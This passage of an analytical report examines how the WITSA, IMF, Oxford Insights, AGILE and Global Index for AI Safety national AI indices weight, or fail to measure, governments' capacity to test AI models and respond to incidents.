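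The part of WITSA's releases closest to the subject of risk is a sub-pillar called Security and Sovereignty, which covers "cybersecurity and sovereignty frameworks". The sources for the index include the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Of the 105 economies scored, 90 do better on this sub-pillar than on Compute and Connectivity. WITSA concludes that most economies now have the capacity to govern AI infrastructure that they have not yet built.

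That conclusion is doubtful. WITSA itself attributes the result to frameworks being cheaper and faster to legislate than data centres are to build. A high score may therefore show only that a country has passed laws, not that it can enforce them. The comparison between the two scores is also shaky. If WITSA scales each indicator against the best performers, and a few countries have most of the world's computing power, nearly everyone else will score low on compute. Their security scores can then look high by comparison even if their rules are modest.

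WITSA's description of this sub-pillar does not cover harm from a system that no one has attacked. WITSA publishes the full methodology and the source of every indicator with its main report, so a government can find out exactly which frameworks count. It can also contest any value it thinks is wrong.

This index also includes public trust, as indicator 6.07, whose number places it in the policy pillar. The data come mainly from polls by Ipsos and Gallup and cover 52 of the 105 economies. Trust is highest in China, India, the United Arab Emirates, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and lowest in Japan and four Nordic countries. WITSA regards low trust as a constraint on the richer economies, which suggests that distrust lowers an economy's score even when it is well founded. Negative social-media sentiment has the same effect in Stanford's tool.

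### Why entrepreneurship comes out weakest

WITSA singles out entrepreneurship, meaning the formation of AI companies and the capital available to them. This pillar has the lowest average score, 30.6, compared with 62.8 for the data pillar, and is among the three weakest pillars in 89 of the 105 economies. Two economies have no entrepreneurship score, which probably explains why WITSA's announcements give the number of scored economies as both 103 and 105.

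The argument also rests on the finding that entrepreneurship and investments correlate most closely with an economy's overall score. Across the seven pillars, WITSA finds a rank correlation of −0.86 between a pillar's average and how closely it tracks an economy's standing on the other six, so the pillars with the lowest averages tend to best separate strong economies from weak ones. WITSA infers that "the scarcest capability is the decisive one".

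The evidence for "decisive" is weak. The correlation is based on only seven pillars, and two of them, entrepreneurship and investments, partly measure the supply of capital, so they tend to move together. A low average may also come from the scaling, as with compute, if most AI companies are in a few places. Rich countries with good universities also tend to have many startups and most other things the index counts, so the correlation does not show that founding more companies would raise the rest.

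The inference matters for safety because of the advice that follows from it. According to WITSA, national strategies have concentrated on things a government can buy or legislate, such as computing power, data rules and training, and economies now differ least on these. It says company formation sets the leaders apart, and that this is "precisely what no ministry can buy directly". A ministry can, however, fund a body that tests AI models. If most countries had one, it would no longer separate strong economies from weak ones, and by WITSA's reasoning it would look unimportant. The same reasoning would make fire brigades look unimportant in any comparison of rich countries, since they all have them.

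WITSA also has a commercial interest in governments acting on the results. Alongside the index, it launched an advisory programme whose upper tiers offer national AI strategies and action plans. It screened its 22 expert reviewers for ties to AI vendors and states that scoring is independent of any commercial relationship. These precautions are sensible, but they do not address the choice of subject. WITSA represents technology industry associations, so its choice to measure growth is unsurprising.

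### The IMF's regulation and ethics dimension

The IMF publishes the full list of indicators for its AI Preparedness Index, and none measures safety capacity. The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* assesses how prepared 174 countries were in 2023 to adopt AI, rather than to lead in inventing it. The IMF rescales each indicator from 0 to 1, averages the indicators within each of four dimensions, and then averages the dimensions. Regulation and ethics is one of the four, so it makes up a quarter of the score, more than twice the share that Stanford gives to policy and governance.

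The table shows what some of the indicators control if each line in the IMF's list counts once.

| Indicator | Dimension | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptability of the legal framework to digital business models | Regulation and ethics | 12.5% |
| Government effectiveness, and voice and accountability | Regulation and ethics | 12.5% |
| AI-related papers and frontier-technology patents | Innovation and economic integration | 4.2% |
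| Average tariff rate | Innovation and economic integration | 4.2% |
| Secure internet servers per million people | Digital infrastructure | 2.5% |
| Reliability of the post | Digital infrastructure | 2.5% |

Regulation and ethics has only two components, shown in the first two rows. The first, from a World Economic Forum survey, concerns how well the law keeps up with new kinds of digital business. The second combines general measures of how well a government works and how far citizens can hold it to account. Both components use survey data on people's perceptions, and neither is about AI. The only indicator in the index that refers directly to AI is the one for papers and patents.

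The IMF includes these measures because it considers good government critical for the effective regulation and ethical oversight of AI. This is plausible, since a state that cannot run a tax office is unlikely to run a good AI regulator, but general competence is at most a precondition for safety capacity. A country with a capable civil service and a free press would score very well even if nobody there could test an AI model. Repealing a law on AI incidents would not lower its score unless the repeal changed the survey answers.

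A presenter at an IMF forum raised much the same objection, noting that the dimension is based mainly on perceptions and does not account for existing laws. Counting laws would bring the index closer to its subject, but it would still show only that they exist.

The IMF also calculated the index by principal component analysis, a statistical method that derives weights from how the indicators vary together, and got equivalent results. This is good evidence that the scores do not depend on the choice of equal weights, but it does not test whether the indicators are the right ones.

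Missing data are a further weakness. The IMF withholds a country's score for a dimension only if fewer than a quarter of the variables are available. The regulation and ethics dimension has so few components that a single survey could be enough to produce a score.

The IMF acknowledges several of these limits and advises readers to use the index as a rough guide to areas for improvement, not for ranking. The public presentation has been less careful. When the IMF launched its online dashboard, ANSA (2024) reported that IMF experts saw countries at different stages in preparing to exploit AI's benefits and "in managing its risks". DigiconAsia noted that regulation and ethics was the weakest dimension worldwide and linked this to many governments not yet having passed comprehensive AI laws. That link is mistaken, because passing such a law would not directly change a country's score.

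### Whether these indices should include safety

There is a good case that an index need only measure what it sets out to measure. Tortoise compares investment, innovation and implementation, and an investor who wants to know where AI companies are raising money does not need a score that also counts government testers. Combining industry and safety measures could do harm, because a large industry would offset weak oversight and the total would be a poor guide to either. People who care about safety might do better with a separate score.

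This defence works best for Tortoise, whose subject is national strength. It works less well for the IMF, because adopting AI safely is part of adopting it well. The IMF accepts this in principle when it justifies including secure servers by saying that security is vital for the "safe implementation" of AI. A hospital that installs a diagnostic system needs some assurance that the system works, and a country where nobody can provide that assurance is less prepared to adopt AI. Evaluation capacity and incident response therefore belong in the index by the IMF's own definition of its subject, but they would be hard to add because few of the 174 countries have any data on them.

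WITSA also has reason to measure whether a country can prevent serious AI accidents. It wants to know whether AI will produce lasting value, and it identifies public consent as the main constraint on mature economies. Serious accidents would presumably damage both, but WITSA's releases mention no indicator of a country's ability to prevent them.

An index can reasonably leave safety out, but a dimension called "regulation and ethics" should measure something about the regulation or ethics of AI. "Legal adaptability and quality of government" would be an accurate name for the IMF's dimension, and it would have made DigiconAsia's misreading less likely.

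How people use an index also matters, whatever its publisher intended. The think tank Chatham House uses Tortoise's ranks to compare countries' AI capacity. According to Gundani (2025), Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, was still presenting the IMF's index in late 2025 as a way for countries to assess their readiness. Haag (2026), in *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, a note from the US Federal Reserve, finds composite indices useful as benchmarks but warns that weighting and aggregation may hide important dimensions of AI capacity. Changing the weights could solve that problem for a dimension an index already includes, but not for safety capacity, which these three indices seem to leave out.

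Erkkilä (2023) goes further, arguing that global indicators orient policymakers but narrow the alternatives they consider, including AI ethics. If that is right, an index can lead policymakers to neglect safety even when all its figures are accurate. But this claim is about how people frame policy, and it would be much harder to show that any government cut a safety programme because of its rank.

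An index that measures only its own subject is hardest to defend when its publisher wants others to base decisions on the scores. WITSA's policy committee plans to embed its data in the work of the G20, the digital plans of the African Union and the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN, and development banks' lending criteria. A lender that relied on the score would have a measure of company formation but not of the borrower's ability to investigate an AI accident. A government that moved money from its AI testers to a startup fund might then get better loan terms.

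## The Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index

The Government AI Readiness Index, from the British consultancy Oxford Insights, comes closer to measuring safety capacity than the IMF's regulation and ethics dimension, which has no measures about AI. Its 2025 edition introduced a Resilience pillar, which includes how governments monitor and prepare for risks from AI.

The report on that edition (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the pillar scores of all 195 countries but does not list the indicators or their weights. Readers can still work out the pillar weights from the scores, which also give some idea of what the Resilience pillar contains.

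### From public services to public benefit

Until 2024 the index measured how ready governments were to use AI in public services. According to *Data Critique*, a page from a University of California, Los Angeles project, the 2024 edition had 40 indicators in three equally weighted pillars: Government, Technology Sector, and Data and Infrastructure. Tashkent Times reported that this edition covered 188 countries. In a September 2025 review, Puerta Pereira classed the index under development and adoption, not governance and responsibility.

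The 2025 edition asks a broader question: "To what extent can a government harness AI to benefit the public?" It has 69 indicators in 14 dimensions, which form six pillars. Iida and colleagues give three reasons for the change:

1. Public services are only one way for AI to benefit people. Governments also buy AI, develop it and promote it in areas such as health and education.
2. Good outcomes are not inevitable. As AI spreads and becomes more capable, it creates larger and more severe problems, so governments also have to limit the harm.
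3. Governments want advice from the index on their whole response to AI.

The second reason makes preventing harm part of readiness. A government that put AI into every hospital but could not tell when a system was failing would not be ready in this sense. This improves on the old question, which a government could have answered well without considering accidents. Its effect on the ranking depends on the index's weights.

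### The theory of change and the weights

The six pillars come from a theory of change, an account of how government action leads to public benefit. A government first needs policy capacity, meaning a clear AI policy, resources for it and international cooperation. It uses that capacity to protect the public interest through governance and to secure infrastructure such as computing power and data. Governance and infrastructure then support the use of AI in the public sector and its development and diffusion through the economy. The sixth pillar, resilience, is part of managing that spread.

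In this sequence, resilience is largely a response to AI already in use. Incident response fits there, but evaluation capacity is most valuable before a system is widely used, so it would fit at least as well with governance.

Iida and colleagues give total scores for some countries in their regional chapters. For 14 countries, the weights in this table reproduce the total to within 0.01 points.

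| Pillar | Weight | United States | France | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Capacity | 10% | 92.50 | 77.50 | 100.00 |
| Governance | 15% | 82.50 | 90.00 | 92.27 |
| AI Infrastructure | 25% | 91.77 | 76.27 | 72.49 |
| Public Sector Adoption | 15% | 92.87 | 97.18 | 68.93 |
| Development and Diffusion | 25% | 88.16 | 68.20 | 68.46 |
| Resilience | 10% | 78.28 | 88.63 | 83.30 |
| **Total** | **100%** | **88.36** | **80.81** | **77.75** |

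For the United Kingdom, for example, the calculation is

0.10 × 100 + 0.15 × 92.27 + 0.25 × 72.49 + 0.15 × 68.93 + 0.25 × 68.46 + 0.10 × 83.30 = 77.75

Fourteen totals are more than enough to determine six weights, so these are very probably the ones that Oxford Insights used.

Infrastructure and development together make up half the score. In the 2024 edition, the two pillars on the technology sector and on data and infrastructure made up two thirds, so the redesign seems to have moved some weight away from industry and equipment. But Resilience and Policy Capacity have the lowest weights, at a tenth each. Resilience is the United States' weakest pillar. If the United States scored zero on it, its total would be 80.54, and it would still rank second, 0.27 points behind France.

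### What the Resilience pillar records

Iida and colleagues define resilience as how well a government copes with the problems that widespread AI use creates for society, the economy and the environment. This includes "preparing for new risks to national safety and security". The definition therefore covers much more than safety capacity. A retraining scheme for workers who lose their jobs to AI would fit it, and so would a laboratory that tests AI models.

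When discussing the pillar or countries' protections against AI risks, the regional chapters mention four things that Oxford Insights appears to have recorded for the safety part.

| What the chapters mention | Closest part of safety capacity | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Membership of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes | Evaluation capacity | That a country has joined |
| A national institute for AI safety or for monitoring AI risk | Evaluation capacity | That a body exists |
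| A commitment in the AI strategy to monitor risks | Evaluation capacity or incident response | That a document contains a promise |
| A detailed risk assessment method in the strategy | Evaluation capacity | That a document describes a method |

The network brings together government bodies that work on AI safety. Iida and colleagues refer to it when they explain the Resilience results for East Asia and the Pacific. The two items on strategies come from a passage on AI protections in sub-Saharan Africa that does not name the pillar, so they may belong to another, such as Governance. The chapters don't connect Resilience with incident reporting or alignment research.

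Even with these clues, a reader of the 2025 report can't tell how many indicators the Resilience pillar has, how much each one counts, or which social, environmental or cybersecurity measures it includes. It is also unclear whether a country with a large testing laboratory scores higher than one with a small office. The earlier *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* did include a methodology annex (Hankins, Fuentes Nettel and colleagues, 2023).

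The scores show that general measures must be a substantial part of the Resilience score. Eighteen countries, including Afghanistan, North Korea and Yemen, score exactly 0 on Policy Capacity. It is very unlikely that any of them has a safety institute or an official method for assessing AI risks. Yet none scores 0 on Resilience, and their average is about 24.

The Pacific is a similar case. Iida and colleagues attribute the region's fifth place on Resilience to Australia and New Zealand, which they say have safety institutes and belong to the network. But the region's other 12 countries average 36 points on Resilience, compared with 7 on Policy Capacity, and most of them have no AI strategy. Something other than AI policy must explain most of their Resilience scores.

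### The share that safety indicators can control

Kiribati, a Pacific island state with about 130,000 people, provides a rough upper limit on the weight of AI safety indicators in the Resilience pillar. It is one of the 18 countries with no points for Policy Capacity, but it scores 41.58 on Resilience. If it scores zero on every AI safety indicator in the pillar, all its points come from other indicators. Even with full marks on those, they must make up at least 41.58 per cent of the pillar. That leaves at most 58.42 per cent for AI safety indicators, or about 5.8 per cent of the total score.

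The 5.8 per cent limit depends on Kiribati's data. If Oxford Insights filled gaps in the safety indicators with estimates, Kiribati could have received points for an institute that does not exist. The limit would then be too low, and the only certain limit would be the pillar's full 10 per cent. However, Kiribati is unlikely to have full marks on every general measure, so the true share is probably below 5.8 per cent. If safety indicators made up half the pillar, they would account for 5 per cent of the total score, slightly less than the responsible AI pillar in Stanford's 2024 edition.

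Other pillars might also contain relevant measures. Governance covers principles for AI, the government's own practices and compliance with regulation, so a law that requires developers to assess risks may raise a country's score. But Iida and colleagues do not describe the pillar as covering the testing of models or the investigation of accidents.

Resilience makes up a tenth of the score, which can matter in a close ranking. If Oxford Insights left it out and kept the proportions of the other weights, the United Kingdom would fall from third to fifth, behind the Netherlands and Germany. Germany would lead the UK by 0.02 points.

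The British government could also lose rank in this index by closing its AI Security Institute, although doing so could not have lowered its rank in Stanford's 2024 edition. Nobody outside Oxford Insights can say how many points the country would lose. If the closure took 20 points off the United Kingdom's Resilience score, its total would fall by 2 points and it would drop to eighth place. A gain of 8 points on AI Infrastructure would make up the loss, because that pillar has two and a half times the weight of Resilience. A gain of that size is plausible, since the government has promised to make its public AI computing clusters at least 20 times larger by 2030.

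### How countries score on Resilience

The three countries ranked highest overall do well on Resilience, but some other results are hard to explain if the pillar measures safety capacity.

| Country | Overall rank | Resilience score | Resilience rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 11 | 90.01 | 1 |
| France | 2 | 88.63 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 83.30 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 78.28 | 9 |
| Kenya | 68 | 70.74 | 18 |
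| Israel | 16 | 61.32 | 33 |
| Jamaica | 99 | 55.94 | 52 |
| United Arab Emirates | 19 | 43.15 | 82 |
| Kiribati | 150 | 41.58 | 88 |

Denmark comes first in this pillar, nearly 7 points ahead of the United Kingdom, whose institute tests the most advanced AI models. Iida and colleagues mention Denmark's work on a Danish language model but no Danish body for testing AI. Denmark may well be better prepared for the social effects of AI, and the EU's AI Act may also have helped its score, since Iida and colleagues credit EU legislation for Western Europe's strength in this pillar. Neither would mean that Danish officials are better than British officials at finding out whether a model is dangerous.

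Jamaica's 52nd place is well above its 99th place overall mainly because its other scores are low. It has only 17.41 points on Development and Diffusion, which has two and a half times the weight of Resilience. Jamaica has published an AI strategy, set up a national AI task force in 2024 and plans to prepare its workforce for AI. These steps are sensible for a small country that mostly uses other countries' models, and they should count toward a pillar about managing social change. Iida and colleagues do not mention anyone in Jamaica who tests AI systems or investigates their failures.

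The United Arab Emirates scores almost 13 points below Jamaica and barely above Kiribati, although one of its universities developed an advanced reasoning model called K2 Think. It is hard to believe that the Emirates' ability to test AI systems is close to Kiribati's, even though a country can be good at building AI and bad at managing its risks. The general measures probably explain much of this result.

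Kenya is the clearest sign that safety institutions raise a country's score. It is the only member of the international network in sub-Saharan Africa, and it leads the region on Resilience by 13 points. The other three countries at the top of the region's overall ranking (South Africa, Mauritius and Nigeria) score between 37 and 43. Membership may not explain the whole gap, because Kenya also has a new AI strategy that may contain relevant commitments. If membership did explain most of the gap, joining the network would have added more than a point to Kenya's total score, whether or not Kenya had staff who could test a model.

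By contrast, Stanford HAI's map shows an operational safety institute in Israel, but Israel scores 9 points lower than Kenya and only slightly higher than Moldova. Either Oxford Insights did not count the institute, or other measures outweighed it.

### Documents and bodies, or performance

All four safety measures that the regional chapters mention are existence indicators. In sub-Saharan Africa, thirteen countries' strategies include a commitment to monitor AI risks, but only four describe a detailed method for assessing them. An index that counted commitments would therefore give credit to more than three times as many countries as one that counted methods. Neither count measures how many of these governments have assessed an AI system, or found a problem and had it fixed.

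It can even be unclear whether a country has an AI safety institute. Iida and colleagues write that Australia and New Zealand have both established one, but Stanford HAI's map does not show an operational institute in either country. The two sources may differ on whether an announced institute counts. This difference matters a lot for safety capacity, since an institute without staff cannot test anything.

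Iida and colleagues say they have kept a strong focus on the positive outcomes of AI, and that their measures capture whether countries achieve these while protecting rights, social institutions and national security. The pillar's general statistics may well describe real outcomes, but a country's record on employment or the environment is weak evidence of how well its government handles dangerous AI systems.

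The index is also designed not to favour one style of government. It accepts both AI laws and voluntary guidance as routes to similar goals. This is fair for many purposes, especially in a comparison of 195 very different countries. It works less well for incident response, because a company can ignore a voluntary request to report an accident, and the accidents it most wants to hide are often the ones a government most needs to know about.

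Levy Yeyati argued in November 2025 that AI readiness indices give a distorted view of countries' capabilities because they reward formal strategies and patents. This criticism applies to the older version of the index, since the redesigned one came out a month later. The new pillar partly addresses it by covering institutes as well as strategies. But a government can also set up an institute mainly for show, and detecting that would require data on the institute's staff, access and tests.

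In defence of Oxford Insights, anyone covering 195 countries can record little more than whether each has a safety institute, and most don't. Knowing which countries have one is useful, but the index would be more useful if it published this in a separate yes-or-no table. At present, readers see only a pillar score that combines the institute with unrelated social statistics, so they can't tell the two apart.

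### Wrong scores in December, and the next edition

Oxford Insights published the 2025 results in December and replaced them in January 2026 because the scores and rankings were wrong. Many press reports still carry the old figures.

| Country | Rank, December 2025 | Rank, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 3 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 3 |
| South Korea | 8 | 5 |
| China | 6 | 8 |
| Philippines | 49 | 43 |

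The correction contradicts at least one headline. Asia Business Daily's *Policy Leadership but Infrastructure Falls Short... Korea's AI Readiness Overtaken by China* matched the December ranking, but the corrected ranking puts South Korea ahead of China. South Korea's Resilience score also fell from 84.99 to 82.71, moving it from third to fifth on that pillar. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) lists the Philippines as 49th, six places below its corrected rank. ComplexDiscovery's *Government AI Readiness Index 2025* gives the United States 87.20 points instead of the corrected 88.36.

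The January report also contains some leftover figures. Its Pacific chapter gives Australia a total of 73.11, but applying the weights that fit the other countries to Australia's pillar scores gives 75.73. New Zealand's total has the same problem, and the chapter ranks the country 38th, while the full table ranks it 37th.

The redesign makes comparisons with earlier years even less reliable than the correction does. Iida and colleagues report that China rose from 23rd place in 2024 to 8th and Spain from 31st to 13th, and they treat both as progress. Over the same period, Singapore fell from second place to seventh. Because the question, the indicators and the weights all changed, no one can tell from the ranks how much of this movement reflects changes in the countries themselves. A rise does not show that a government became better at managing AI risks, because the Resilience pillar has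 no 2024 score for comparison.

A 2026 edition is in preparation. In late October 2026, Oxford Insights' home page, *We make technology work for the public good*, still listed the 2025 edition as current. Iida and colleagues promised to refine the method in 2026, and in August the company explained on its website why it was inviting governments to submit evidence. These submissions could help the index measure safety capacity, since outside researchers can easily miss a testing team inside a ministry. They would also favour governments with the staff to prepare a good submission, and a government is unlikely to send evidence that its safety institute has lost its funding.

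Oxford Insights also works for some of the governments it ranks, including those of the United Kingdom, Bulgaria and Kenya. Nothing suggests that this affects their scores. But because governments supply part of the evidence and some are clients, publishing the indicators, the weights and the evidence for each score alongside the ranking is more important.

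## The AGILE Index and the Global Index for AI Safety

A research group in Beijing produces two indices, each covering 40 countries. Unlike Oxford Insights in 2025, it publishes the indicators and data sources for both. The AGILE Index (AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index) ranks countries on how they govern AI. The Global Index for AI Safety deals only with safety, so it comes closer to measuring safety capacity than the Stanford, Tortoise, WITSA, IMF and Oxford Insights indices do.

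Yi Zeng, a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, leads the group. Zeng is also the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) and a board member of China's national governance committee for new-generation AI. A national science and technology programme and Beijing's municipal science commission funded the group's work on both indices in 2025. The group therefore ranks China, whose government funds it, against China's rivals. It also scores countries for having safety institutes like the one Zeng runs.

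These ties are a good reason to check the method, but they don't predict the results very well. China comes first in the AGILE Index 2025 but third in the safety index. Other Chinese institutions also rank the United States ahead of China. The United States has come first in all seven years of the state-run Global AI Innovation Index, as 刘 reported. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes a separate governance index that ranks the United States first and China second.

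### Matching governance to development

*AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that "the level of governance should match the level of development". The first edition, *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2024* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2024), explains that too little governance lets AI harm society and too much stifles innovation. The 2025 edition has 43 indicators, grouped into 17 dimensions under four pillars.

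| Pillar | Indicators | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Development level | 9 | Papers, researchers, patents, large AI systems, computing, investment |
| Governance environment | 4 | Recorded AI incidents; general quality of government and level of development |
| Governance instruments | 13 | Strategies, governance bodies, principles, impact assessment, standards, laws, international participation |
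| Governance effectiveness | 17 | Public understanding and acceptance of AI, inclusion, open models and data, governance research |

The team averages the indicators within each dimension, then the dimensions within each pillar, then the four pillars, so each pillar makes up a quarter of the score.

This formula does not measure whether governance matches development. Suppose a country scores 60 on all four pillars, and then its AI industry grows until its development score reaches 90 while the other scores stay the same. Its total rises from 60 to 67.5, although by the team's principle its governance has fallen behind. To measure the match, an index would have to compare the development and governance scores, for example by subtracting one from the other.

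The team does make this comparison elsewhere in the report, where it sorts countries into four types. Ireland, Israel and New Zealand are "governance shortfallers", whose AI research and industry have outgrown their rules. France, South Korea and Canada are "governance overachievers". This classification follows the principle better than the ranking does and would be more useful to a government that wants to know whether it is doing enough.

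The effectiveness pillar also has a misleading name. None of its 17 indicators measures whether any rule or regulator prevented harm. They include the share of people who trust AI, companies' willingness to adopt it, the gender balance among researchers, and internet use among older people. China (82) and India (66) had the highest scores on this pillar among the 14 countries in the 2024 edition, and both have very high public trust in AI. Trust may follow from good governance, but people can also trust a system because they haven't been told about its failures.

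The table shows the share of the score that some indicators carry. The team rescales some dimensions before averaging them, so an indicator's actual influence can differ from its share.

| Indicator | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Recorded AI incidents | 12.5% |
| Existence of an AI governance body | 3.6% |
| Existence of an AI impact assessment mechanism | 3.6% |
| Papers on AI safety and security | 1.7% |
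| Comprehensive national AI law | 1.2% |
| Existence of a national AI strategy | 0.9% |

Only the count of safety and security papers deals solely with AI safety. The 2024 edition also counted regulatory sandboxes (schemes for trying out products under a regulator's supervision) that countries used to test the safety of financial AI, but the 2025 list no longer includes them. The strategy indicator no longer distinguishes between countries, because all 40 now have a strategy.

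### Recorded incidents as a burden

A country loses points in the AGILE Index for recorded AI incidents. The index counts incidents in four public databases, both in total and relative to the size of the country's economy, and subtracts the resulting score from 100. The result makes up half of the governance environment pillar and has about ten times the weight of a comprehensive AI law.

Zeng and colleagues treat incidents as pressure on a government rather than proof that it has failed, because more incidents make governance more urgent. That is sensible, but it's a reason to expect more from a country, not to deduct points. Deducting points for incidents is like marking down a hospital because its patients arrive sicker. A government with many incidents and an excellent system for investigating them can score lower than one with few incidents and no such system.

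A low incident count could mean that a country's AI systems are safe, that few people there use AI, or that nobody reports the failures. Use and reporting appear to matter a great deal. In the 2024 edition, the United States accounted for 67 per cent of the incidents involving the 14 countries, China for 9.3 per cent and South Africa for 0.1 per cent. Differences in safety alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap between the United States and South Africa. South Africa has far fewer AI companies, and its failures probably attract less attention from the journalists and volunteers whose reports fill such databases.

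The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor recorded 366 incidents in 2022, 3,902 in 2023 and 7,979 in 2024. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many more people used AI and the press wrote much more about it. The real number of failures surely rose too, but a tenfold increase in one year must partly reflect the extra press attention.

The penalty also affects how rich and poor countries compare. High-income countries average 58 on governance instruments, against 38 for the others. On governance environment they average 71, against 72, even though they generally do better on quality of government, which makes up half of that pillar. Poorer countries close the gap on the other half because they have fewer recorded incidents. This gives governments some reason to avoid setting up a public register of AI failures.

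### How the United States lost first place

In the 2024 edition, the United States came first with 72.3 points and China second with 68.5. In 2025 they changed places. Zeng and colleagues attribute the American fall mainly to a more lenient policy on AI legislation, such as the repeal of Executive Order 14110. President Biden signed the order in 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Among other things, it required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government.

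The effect of the repeal on the American score is easy to calculate. The team gives 100 points for a comprehensive national AI law or regulation in force, 50 for one in preparation, and 0 for neither. Executive orders count as law. After the repeal, the team regarded the United States as still drafting legislation, so the indicator should have fallen from 100 to 50. It is one of three indicators in the legislation dimension, which is one of seven in its pillar, which is one of four in the index:

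50 × 1/3 × 1/7 × 1/4 = 0.6 points

The United States had led by 3.8 points. Falling from full marks to zero on all three legislation indicators would have lowered its total by only 3.6. The repeal could have decided the order only if other changes had already narrowed the lead to 0.6 points or less. A 5-point rise in the American incident score would have lowered the total by just as much as the repeal.

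Among many other changes, the index expanded from 14 countries to 40, which changed the averages it scales each country against. At least 13 of the 39 indicators used data from Tortoise's index in 2024, and none did in 2025. Zeng and colleagues also credit China with more consistent and stable policies, but by their own rules China should score 50 on the same legislation indicator, since it was still drafting a general AI law. The repeal therefore removed an American advantage on that indicator and left the two countries level.

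The scoring rules in the July 2025 preview text contradict the explanation. They list the United States as an example of a country that scores 100 because it has comprehensive AI rules in force and others in preparation. The example may be left over from a draft written before the repeal. Zeng and colleagues posted a revised version on 30 July 2025.

The method of scaling also matters for the gap between the two countries. The team starts with this formula and cuts off results below 0 or above 100:

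normalised score = 25 × (value − average) / standard deviation + 50

The team's method then sets aside the countries with the highest scores and repeats the calculation for the rest, so that small differences among them remain visible. The 2024 edition uses the example of important machine-learning systems, of which the United States had 255, China 44 and Japan 2. Min-max normalisation gives China 17 points and Japan 1, while the team's method gives them 65 and 15. This separates the smaller producers, as the team intended, but it also makes a dominant country look less dominant. The United States gets 100 either way, so its lead over China on this measure shrinks from 83 points to 35.

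The repeal of Executive Order 14110 reduced safety capacity because the government no longer required developers to tell it about dangerous results. The loss shows up in the AGILE Index only because the order had counted as a comprehensive AI law. A comprehensive replacement law that promoted data centres and required no testing would have returned the indicator to 100.

### What goes into the Global Index for AI Safety

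The safety index dates from 7 February 2025. *Global Index for AI Safety* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an assessment of national capabilities, current status and preparedness for AI safety challenges. It has six pillars and twelve dimensions. The methodology table gives weights only for the last pillar, where the government's part counts for 60 per cent and industry's for 40. The last column below is based on the assumption that everything else is weighted equally, as in the AGILE Index.

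| Pillar | Dimension | Source | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance environment | Cybersecurity status | International Telecommunication Union's Global Cybersecurity Index | 8.3% |
| | AI safety incidents | OECD AI Incidents Monitor | 8.3% |
| National institutions | Safety institutes, networks, laboratories and consortiums | The team's survey of public information | 16.7% |
| Governance instruments | Laws and regulations | The team's survey | 8.3% |
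| | Technical and policy frameworks | The team's survey | 8.3% |
| Research status | Safety papers | DBLP, a database of computer science papers | 8.3% |
| | Safety patents | World Intellectual Property Organization | 8.3% |
| International participation | Government | Ten meetings and statements, 2023–2024 | 5.6% |
| | Industry | The same ten | 5.6% |
| | Academia and civil society | The same ten | 5.6% |
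| Existential safety preemption | Government plans | The team's assessment | 10.0% |
| | Company grades | Future of Life Institute's 2024 AI Safety Index | 6.7% |

The United States scored 76.0, which fits equal weights well. With equal weights, a country would score about 76 if it had full marks for institutions, instruments, research and participation, half marks for environment and a few points for its companies' grades.

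The twelve dimensions cover evaluation capacity and alignment research but not incident response. The incident dimension counts failures, and none of the dimensions covers duties to report them or bodies that investigate them. A reporting duty could raise a country's score if the team counted the law that contains it, but more reports could then lower the score again.

The table shows the first five countries and some others, with what the team recorded for each.

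| Rank | Country | Score | Safety institution | Law and framework | Meetings and statements, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | 76.0 | Yes | Both | 10 |
| 2 | United Kingdom | 74.6 | Yes | Both | 9 |
| 3 | China | 72.7 | Yes | Both | 7 |
| 4 | South Korea | 70.3 | Yes | Both | 7 |
| 5 | Japan | 66.6 | Yes | Both | 6 |
| 9 | Germany | 49.4 | No | Both | 5 |
| 13 | Argentina | 27.9 | Yes | Neither | 0 |
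| 23 | Israel | 25.0 | No | Neither | 3 |
| 37 | Denmark | 19.1 | No | Neither | 0 |
| 40 | Peru | 15.8 | No | Neither | 0 |

The order at the top is plausible, because the United States and the United Kingdom had the best-known government testing bodies when the index came out. Further down, the score mostly depends on whether a country appears in the team's lists. Denmark is 37th out of 40, although it came first in the world on the Resilience pillar of the Oxford Insights index. At most one of these results can be a good measure of how well Denmark would handle a dangerous AI system.

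Peru has no institution, instruments, recorded participation or graded company, so all its 15.8 points must come from cybersecurity, a low number of incidents and a little research, none of which requires anyone who can tell whether a model is dangerous.

### Which bodies count as safety institutions

The team counted nine countries, plus the European Union, that had a safety institution. Eight of those nine countries hold the top eight places in the ranking. This is the first index in which closing a testing body would substantially lower a country's score. If the institutions pillar makes up a sixth of the total and the United Kingdom lost all its credit for it, the country's score would fall from 74.6 to 57.9 and it would drop from second place to seventh.

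The bodies in the list are very different from one another, however.

| Country | What the team lists |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Safety Institute; Laboratory for AI Security Research |
| United States | AI Safety Institute and its consortium |
| China | China AI Development and Safety Network |
| France | An AI evaluation centre |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, which the government designated as its safety institute |
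| Argentina | Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security |

A network such as China's may connect excellent laboratories, but its existence doesn't show whether any member is allowed to examine a company's unreleased model. The French entry is based on a May 2024 agreement in which two public bodies, the research institute Inria and the testing laboratory LNE, planned to set up an evaluation programme, not on a working programme. The list dates from February 2025, and some of the bodies on it have since changed their names or their work.

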